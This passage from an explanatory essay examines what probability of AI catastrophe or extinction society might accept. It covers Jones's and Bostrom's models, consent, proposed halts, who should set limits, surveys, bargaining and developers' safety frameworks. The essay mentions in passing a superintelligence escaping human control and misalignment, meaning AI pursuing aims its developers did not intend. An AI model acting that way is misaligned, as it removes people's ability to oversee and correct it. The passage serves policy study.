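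If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1, because *v* is already above 5. Jones calls both figures "completely made up". A small change in a number that nobody knows can therefore change the answer from accepting a one-in-three risk to accepting none.

The second model has a single gamble at the start. Either everyone dies at once, or people enjoy faster growth from then on and perhaps live twice as long, 200 years on average instead of 100. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

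| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. With γ at 2, if death counts as 0, an average American's life today counts as 6 and a life of infinite wealth as 7. That gain alone would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. Once Jones allows for this, the limit halves to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

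The value of longer life is not capped in this way. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, so the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when AI halves the death rate.

Even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is about 19,000 times the total risk that Russell's looser limit would allow over a century. Much of the gap arises because Jones has society choose between taking the gamble now and never using the AI. As he points out, it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden's extension of the model (2024) adds the option of a pause for safety work, and his corrected results include cases where some pause is best. The figures in the table are therefore the most risk that anyone should accept when no safer option exists. A regulator who used them as ordinary limits would allow developers to skip precautions.

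The method's answers range from 1.9% to 95%, so critics can fairly object that it doesn't settle much. Jones says he aims to show which assumptions matter, and the models do this well. For example, someone willing to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of growth must think that extra money keeps making people better off almost indefinitely. Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing.

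### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for warning about extinction from AI, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and disease, which kill about 170,000 people a day.

His simplest model considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years, since so few people die at that age. With *x* as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

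(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation gives 33%. Jones's figures for longer lives are lower than 97% mainly because he assumes that lifespans double, while Bostrom multiplies the remaining years by 35.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching the technology at a 97% risk, because waiting may make it safer. His next model weighs that safety gain against the deaths that occur during the wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. People alive today then do best if the launch comes after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%.

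However, this model overstates the harm of a short wait. To represent 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With 0.8% in his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. The correct figure on his assumptions is somewhat higher, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

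In later versions, Bostrom lets people care less about the distant future and value each additional year of life slightly less than the one before. Both changes can favour a longer wait. He also assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of these versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

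### Counting people who don't exist yet

All of Bostrom's calculations leave out future generations. In the online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but set it aside because the text was already so long. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if policymakers may act on it.

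The omission greatly changes the answer. The expected harm depends on how much would be lost in an extinction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that nobody can quantify that loss without making explicit choices about values. If each person alive today would otherwise have a hundred descendants, and each descendant counts as much as a living person, the loss is about a hundred times larger than if only living people count. A benefit that goes only to people alive today then justifies about a hundredth of the risk.

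Counting future people also changes how long to wait before deploying AGI. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival doesn't see ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry, because new generations replace the people who die. The reason to hurry is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of AI against these other dangers.

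In the earlier example, the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Suppose that other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year and that a successful AI would remove them. The best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from AI is 0.9%. If the other dangers total only 1 in 10,000 a year, the best wait is about 60 years, and the risk at launch is 0.1%. In Bostrom's version, the best time to launch for people alive today was after nine years, at a risk of 19%.

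Even these lower figures far exceed the limits in other industries. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish actors would rationally take even larger risks.

In Jones's analysis, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI does not lengthen life. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It falls to zero if the future counts fully. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

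This is because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In the model, a successful launch therefore creates an enormous number of extra people. In a simpler version, where the same number of people are born each year and their lifespans double, the acceptable risk is 50%. Anyone who cares more about humanity surviving than about it growing as large as possible will reject both figures.

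*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that people who expect a high risk of extinction in later years should discount the future more, which weakens their reason to prevent extinction now. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, but only about 100 years if it is 1 in 100, which leaves a tenth as much future to protect.

Even moderate concern for future people raises the optimal amount of safety spending. When Jones added one future generation the size of today's population to his spending model, the optimal amount rose from 15.8% of output a year to 29.5%.

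### Whose permission?

Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) opens with a hypothetical taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would of course refuse.

A cost-benefit analyst would object too, since the jump costs each passenger $100,000 in risk and saves only five minutes. To separate the two standards, suppose the driver will win a prize for arriving on time and will give each passenger $200,000 of it. The jump now passes the cost-benefit test, but most of us would still think the driver has to ask the passengers first.

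According to the argument from consent, it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, even if they would gain on average. Advanced AI may expose everyone on earth to such a risk, and its developers haven't asked most of them. The developers should therefore get people's agreement or reduce the risk until it is no longer serious.

Taken strictly, the first premise would forbid driving, since motorists endanger pedestrians without asking them. But the risk from one car is tiny, most people benefit from roads, and voters can change the speed limit. With AI, the risk could be large and the benefits unevenly shared. A company's investors might make fortunes, while a farmer who has never used its products would face the same chance of dying as they do.

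People's interests also differ, so no single limit can suit everyone. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, a launch raises the life expectancy of someone with 8 years left if the risk is below 71%. For someone with 60 years left, the risk has to be below 25%. A launch at 50% risk would therefore raise the first person's life expectancy but lower the second's.

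Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry. This assumes that the poor would get the new treatments, but tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, decades after doctors learned to cure it. Bostrom also acknowledges that the leading country and the people who launch the technology might gain more than others, but leaves that outside his analysis.

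Häggström asks for informed consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He doesn't require everyone to agree, because a single objector could then block the technology forever.

There is a good case that a majority vote would justify imposing some risk of AI catastrophe on everyone, including people who voted against it. Democracies already impose other risks in this way, for example when they build nuclear power stations. Someone has to set the limit, and a majority has a better claim to do so than the head of a company.

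But the losers of most majority decisions survive and can campaign to reverse them. People who oppose a chemical plant can also move away, though not always easily, whereas nobody could move away from a superintelligence that had escaped human control. The world's two billion or so children couldn't vote, and neither could anyone not yet born. If 70% of adults voted for a launch with a 5% chance of extinction, it's hard to see how their votes could waive the other 30%'s claim not to be killed.

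Majority consent therefore seems necessary for a serious risk but not sufficient. Some existing limits, such as the British upper limit on individual risk, protect people regardless of what others would gain. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities also have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are particularly vulnerable. A similar rule for AI would set a maximum that no vote could raise and let voters decide whether to accept any risk below it.

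A woman with incurable cancer, however, might say that she never consented to the delay, and that the majority who voted for it are taking away her only chance. Many people would answer that failing to rescue her is less bad than exposing others to danger without their consent. But that is a moral claim, and the people who would die because of the delay have the strongest reason to doubt it.

### Refusing to name a number

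Some people think that no stated probability of extinction is acceptable, because extinction is permanent, nobody could compensate the victims, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. They think it shouldn't be weighed against longer lives or greater wealth. In his memoir, Compton takes a similar position on the atomic bomb.

If this means the probability must be zero, it rules out every option. A ban on AI also carries some chance of extinction, because AI might have prevented a pandemic or a war. A more defensible version is that we should not name a number for now, because nobody understands these systems well enough for a number to mean much.

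The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, is closer to this second version. According to Scher and colleagues, it calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be "done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The ban combines precaution with a form of consent and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology.

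The scientists would still eventually have to decide what "safely" means, which requires a threshold. The statement postpones that choice until people know more, which is an advantage.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would put such a prohibition into effect. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations and monitors those above 10²². The halt might last for decades. They admit it would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and create some risk of authoritarian control, but they think racing ahead is worse. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would continue the halt until the catastrophic risks are "mitigated", but they don't say how low a risk would be acceptable.

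*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happened when the European Commission insisted that medical device manufacturers reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the expense. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where to stop. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document, so manufacturers presumably went on making trade-offs out of public view. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, under which companies have to justify their trade-offs openly and affected people have a say.

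A medical device is a poor analogy for superintelligence in one respect, because a flawed device kills only some patients and the manufacturer can recall it. But an AI company, with far more money at stake, would be at least as tempted to hide a trade-off.

Bostrom responds to calls for a halt by arguing that the world isn't safe without superintelligence either. If we assume, very generously, that AI would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. That equals the expected deaths from a 0.8% chance of extinction. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is now 10% and a five-year halt would cut it to 5%. The halt would prevent 400 million expected deaths from AI but allow about 310 million from other causes, so it would be narrowly worthwhile even if we counted only people alive today. If we also count future generations,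 the case for a halt becomes overwhelming.

A halt might also fail to reduce the risk, and Bostrom lists ways it could backfire. Research might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries, and computers would keep improving, so progress could be dangerously fast when the halt ended. If the five-year halt in the example cut the risk only from 10% to 7%, it would prevent 240 million expected deaths but allow 310 million, so people alive today would be worse off on average.

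Someone who prioritizes humanity's survival would still choose that halt, as long as other dangers had less than a 3% chance of causing extinction in the meantime. Governments could reverse a mistaken halt but not an extinction, although Bostrom fears that they might let the halt become permanent.

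## Who should set the limit?

Whichever standard is right, someone has to apply it and announce a figure. That could be each developer, the developers together, national regulators, an international body or the people at risk. Whoever sets the limit should understand the technology, have little to gain from setting it badly, and have enough legitimacy that people who dislike it still have reason to accept it. National regulators probably come closest to meeting these conditions, but they can't protect their citizens from AI developed under a looser limit in another country.

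### Each developer for itself

An AI company can test a new model before anyone outside has seen it, so it is well placed to estimate the risk. That doesn't entitle it to choose the limit, just as knowing more about steel than anyone on the council didn't entitle the town's engineer to decide how much danger the residents should live with.

A company also keeps the profits from a release while other people bear most of the possible harm. Suppose a new model is worth $5 billion, all of which goes to the company, but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 2,000. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so on financial grounds alone it gains from the release if the chance is below 1 in 100, a limit 20 times looser.

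Executives care about more than money, and they would die in an extinction like everyone else, but a cautious company may lose its customers to a less cautious one. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

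### Developers together

A shared limit would relieve some of this pressure, because no company would lose business to a rival by obeying it. It wouldn't close the gap between what the companies could lose and what everyone else could lose. It may also be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have made them, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.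 According to Huamani, they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and three days later Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the companies were already cooperating. But according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI was also asking Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would break the law.

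Officials in Washington criticized the idea. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt by the largest companies to keep smaller ones out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

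The legal uncertainty is real, though the critics may be right about some companies' motives. The Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines on collaboration among competitors at the end of its term. In February 2026 the two antitrust agencies asked the public what new guidance might cover (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial.

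The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special legal protection, and published their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition.

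A third expert doubted that the law allows anyone to weigh safety against competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to consider that defence.

A shared risk limit is probably easier to defend than an agreed pace of release, because a company that makes its systems safer could still release them as fast as it likes. Dividing up a total would be harder to defend. If ten companies each took a tenth of society's risk allowance, the result would look much like a cartel's production quotas. The companies would avoid most of these problems if a public authority set the limit and the shares.

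### What 166 experts preferred

Between September and October 2024, researchers from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, and the University of Oxford surveyed experts on thresholds for advanced AI. They invited 379 people, about 70% of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers, and 166 took part. As Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describe, participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of the statements concerned who should set the thresholds:

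| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants rejected "AI companies alone" more strongly than any of the other 97 statements, and rejected governments alone much more mildly. One likely reason for the difference is their strong concern about conflicts of interest. Their agreement that such conflicts can influence the choice of thresholds (1.54) was the second highest in the survey.

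The support for panels doesn't show whose limit participants think should prevail if the companies on a panel want 1 in 10,000 and the affected people want 1 in a billion. The statement didn't make them choose, and it's easy to agree that everyone should be involved. When participants rated whose advice to seek, they put academics first (1.43) and the general public last (0.66). Academics were also the largest group among the participants who gave their occupation. Some participants worried that the public, including the people most at risk, lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

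The experts gave only weak support to stating thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They more strongly supported thresholds that external parties can verify (1.56) and governments can enforce (1.46). A panel can't send inspectors or fine anyone, so even if a panel chose the limit, a regulator would have to enforce it.

Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public. The researchers call their findings suggestive, partly because asking about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea.

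### The case for regulators

Koessler and colleagues, writing for GovAI, regard regulators as the most legitimate authority to set risk thresholds for AI. Setting a limit means deciding how much danger people must live with for benefits that may go to someone else. A regulator gets its power to make such decisions from an elected legislature. The regulator usually has to publish its reasons, people who disagree can challenge it in court, and voters can replace the government that appointed its leaders. A company's board answers mainly to shareholders, a small and unusually wealthy part of the population at risk.

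Having a regulator set the limit doesn't conflict much with the experts' preference for panels, because the regulator can hear from everyone before deciding. American nuclear regulators did roughly this in the 1980s, when they heard several rival proposals before choosing a limit of 0.1% of everyday risks. People could criticise that figure because they knew who had chosen it and why.

Regulators know less than developers about the newest systems and often depend on them for data. This disadvantage matters more for checking whether a system meets a limit than for choosing the limit. Regulators can also require companies to hand over test results.

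Regulators' incentives are a more serious problem. They may set limits that are too strict, because an official who allows a disaster will face an inquiry, whereas nobody can name the patients who died because a cautious rule delayed a cure. Political leaders can also push regulators to set looser limits. President Trump rejected the calls for AI regulation in September 2026, and his administration has emphasised staying ahead of China. A regulator under that pressure has a conflict of interest too, although it concerns national power rather than profit.

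The public seems to fear too little AI regulation more than too much. In a 2025 survey, 933 Australians had to choose which worried them more, and 74% chose their government regulating AI too little, while 26% chose it regulating too much. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports these results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

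### One country's limit, everyone's risk

A loose limit on AI risk in one country could endanger people everywhere, whereas a loose British limit on chemical plants doesn't endanger anyone in Rotterdam, since an explosion would stay in Britain. Suppose nine countries each hold the yearly risk of extinction from their AI systems to 1 in 100 million, and a tenth allows 1 in 10,000. Everyone in all ten countries then faces a yearly risk slightly above 1 in 10,000, despite the nine strict limits. A country can keep unsafe foreign aircraft out of its airspace, but banning a foreign AI product doesn't remove the danger it poses to the world.

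The tenth country's regulator might be doing its job well by its own standards. Suppose it adopts the cost-benefit limit of about 1 in 42,000 a year, based on a benefit of $240 to each American. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If nobody else benefits, and the regulator values a foreigner's life as highly as an American's, the limit tightens to about 1 in a million a year. A regulator that ignores foreigners would therefore choose a limit about 24 times too loose for the world as a whole. Foreigners would also bear the risk without being able to vote against it, so a national regulator has no legitimate authority to accept it for them.

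An international body could represent everyone, but it would also have problems of legitimacy. One vote per country would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people as much say as India's 1.4 billion, while votes in proportion to population would give India and China more than a third of the total. Governments would also have to grant the body real inspection powers. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose avoids some of these problems by starting with a coalition led by the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Other countries would still have less say than those two.

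In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) uses game theory to analyse whether powerful countries would agree to a common limit. Governments can commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, or they can refuse. Their choice depends on how many years the restricted route would take and how much of AI's economic value they would get along the way. If the route is too long and unprofitable, countries don't want an agreement. In the middle range they face a prisoner's dilemma, where all would gain from an agreement but each does better by breaking it. If the route is short and profitable enough, each country prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Dalrymple's targets for the route were less than 15 years and more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

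The model is simple and those numbers are rough, but it shows how technical progress could make a treaty easier. If safe systems become nearly as useful as unsafe ones, a government gives up less by accepting a strict limit. By May 2026, however, the programme's new director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international consensus had become less likely, and the programme turned towards making society more resilient.

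### Asking people directly

If legitimacy comes from the people at risk, a government could ask them what risk they would accept. The Australian survey came close to this. According to Noetel, 94% of respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even 50-year delays, though many of them would die before such a delay ended. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

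These answers are much more cautious than the economic models. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, 20 extra years of life justify a 33% risk of death. Most respondents also favoured a delay that would fail his test for people alive today. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points prevents at most 360 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent all other deaths, about 620 million people would die because of a ten-year delay. Perhaps the respondents doubted that AI would save so many people, cared about future generations, thought it worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them, or hadn't been told that waiting could also lead to deaths.

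Noetel says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide, and compares the AI risk to five Boeing Dreamliner crashes every day. With about 330 people on each aircraft, five crashes a day would kill about 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times the number he gives for aviation.

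It is less obvious how a forecast about AI turns into 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel's lowest estimate is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 1 in 3,750 per year if we spread it over 75 years. Depending on what we compare, that figure gives very different multiples:

| Comparison | AI risk as a multiple of aviation risk |
|---|---|
| AI risk up to 2100 against one flight | 600,000 |
| One year of AI risk against one flight | 8,000 |
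| Expected deaths per year, if a catastrophe kills everyone | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 1,400 |

The figure of 4,000 lies between the last two, so it probably mixes disasters of different sizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with good track records put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. If we assume that the disasters short of extinction kill exactly a tenth, these forecasts come to about 590,000 expected deaths a year, or 3,900 times the toll from aviation. The tournament's AI experts put the same chances at 12% and 3%, which comes to about 28,000 times the aviation toll, compared with Noetel's figure of 30,000 for AI experts.

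The arithmetic behind "4,000 times" seems sound if we accept the forecasts, but the multiple is sensitive to its inputs. More than two thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. The aviation figure is also small enough for a single crash to change it, since each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed more than 150 people.

It's harder to say what limit the 94% wanted. If they meant that AI should cause no more expected deaths than aviation does, the limit on extinction would be 150 in 8 billion, or about 1 in 53 million per year, only about twice Russell's looser figure. But they might instead have meant that using an AI system should be as safe as taking a flight. With a billion uses a day, a 1 in 30 million chance of death per use would kill about 12,000 people a year, 80 times as many as aviation. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and meant that AI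 should be very safe.

Respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile if we read them as limits. Even after the ten-year delay, a 0.5% risk of everyone dying by 2100 would be about 3,600 times the toll from aviation. If 94% demanded aviation's standard while only half refused the 1% gamble, many people apparently demanded that standard without refusing the gamble.

People struggle to judge very small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told different groups of people that a chemical plant posed a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant as about equally safe. People took account of the differences only when the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with more familiar risks. The candidate limits for AI go down to 1 in a billion and far lower, so a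 poll that simply asked people to pick one would get nearly random answers.

Comparisons help, but they also influence people's answers. Aviation is famous for its safety, and few people would say that a new technology should be more dangerous than flying. If the question had used driving, which is far deadlier but accepted by most people, a majority might well have agreed to that standard too.

Pollsters could also word the delay question differently. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% is the same as raising the chance of avoiding one from 95% to 99.5%, which sounds like a smaller gain. Spread over 75 years, the same cut takes the yearly risk from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 15,000, and some people would consider both negligible. Describing patients who would die during the delay would probably lower support for delay. With 80% in favour, the result might hold under any of these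 versions, but pollsters would have to test them.

The survey is therefore good evidence that most Australians would give up some speed for safety, which a regulator should know, but it is poor evidence for any particular limit.

### Deliberating and bargaining

People might give more useful answers if they had time to hear from experts and argue with one another. ARIA built this idea into its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.4 million for work on the programme's place in society. ARIA wanted tools for deliberating about acceptable risk in a given field, such as an electricity grid. It also wanted methods for deriving F-N curves from the public's views, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for groups whose goals and risk tolerances remain irreconcilable after they have talked.

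ARIA chose six teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads a project on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on writing specifications through deliberation. The other four projects cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, and ways to verify safety without exposing private information.

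The wider programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial AI models had improved so fast that he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop the machine learning. The £18 million for that work went to mathematical tools instead, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Ammann still lists deliberation and bargaining over acceptable risk among the programme's aims, but as open challenges. She wants specifications that are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", but her thesis doesn't propose a limit. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

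A bargaining method proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950 illustrates what such a process would involve. Each side scores the possible agreements and the outcome if the talks fail. The method selects the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' gains compared with failure. Multiplying the gains favours agreements that give both sides something.

Suppose seriously ill patients and healthy young parents are bargaining over a yearly limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Both groups want the benefits of AI, but the patients want them sooner. If the talks fail, the government will ban advanced AI, an outcome both groups score as 0.

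| Limit per year | Patients' score | Parents' score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 5 | **30** |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The method selects 1 in a million. Now suppose that if the talks fail, developers will carry on without any limit. The parents score this 0, the same as a ban, but the patients score it 5 because they would at least get new treatments. The patients' gain from a limit of 1 in 10,000 is now 4, so the product is 4 × 2 = 8. Their gain from 1 in a million is only 1, so the product is 1 × 5 = 5. They would refuse 1 in 100 million. The method now selects 1 in 10,000, a limit 100 times looser, although nobody's scores for the three limits have changed. A government that wants a fair bargain therefore has to decide first what developers may do if there is no agreement.

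Nash's method also rewards people who misstate their scores. The patients, for example, could pretend that a strict limit is worthless to them. Voting by median is harder to manipulate. Each member of a panel names the highest risk they would accept, and the middle answer becomes the limit. Suppose five people answer 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. The median is 1 in a million, while the average is about 1 in 5,000, almost entirely because of the first person. If that person answered 1 in 10 instead, the average would rise to about 1 in 50 and the median would stay the same.

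The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so a dying patient's answer counts the same as that of someone with only a mild preference. It also depends on who is on the panel. If two more people who would accept 1 in 1,000 join, the median rises to 1 in 100,000. The organisers could loosen the limit tenfold by choosing whom to invite, which is a good reason to select the members by lottery.

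## What limits do AI developers and laws state today?

AI developers currently choose their own risk limits, and the main laws on catastrophic AI risk allow this. Several companies and two U.S. states have specified how many deaths or how much damage counts as a catastrophe. But when researchers graded twelve developers' safety policies in late 2025, none of the developers said what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

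### The promise at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to define "intolerable" risks in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for measuring and controlling the severe risks of their most capable models. If a company couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK government announced that 27 countries had also agreed by the end of the summit to develop shared thresholds.

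Companies that promised to keep risks below a threshold had to choose one, but they could decide what kind to use, and most chose levels of AI ability rather than a numerical risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework. Another six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised one but not published it.

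### How three developers word it

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Stelling and colleagues point out that it's unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. OpenAI defines its thresholds for AI ability more precisely. One is an AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its highest, "critical" level of ability. Its leaders make all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", but the framework doesn't specify how much risk they would accept.

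Google DeepMind's 2025 framework bases its thresholds on a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". For misalignment, where an AI pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, the company sets no criteria for acceptable risk because it considers its thresholds exploratory. An earlier version described an AI that speeds up AI research to about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the later one replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

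Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", without saying what those levels were. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

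Under the recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" that, for example, a model's help won't make small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a deadly man-made epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. That adds a risk of 1 in 9,000 a year, more than 10,000 times the looser limit that Stuart Russell proposed for extinction, yet some people would call an 11% increase insignificant.

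Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses numbers to describe ability. A model crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI also crosses the threshold if it doubles the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is worth an 81-fold increase.

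Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that assesses the remaining risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic says on its website that these reports "quantify risk", but its August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims about misalignment in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Readers can't tell from those words whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead, and a higher rating doesn't automatically stop them.

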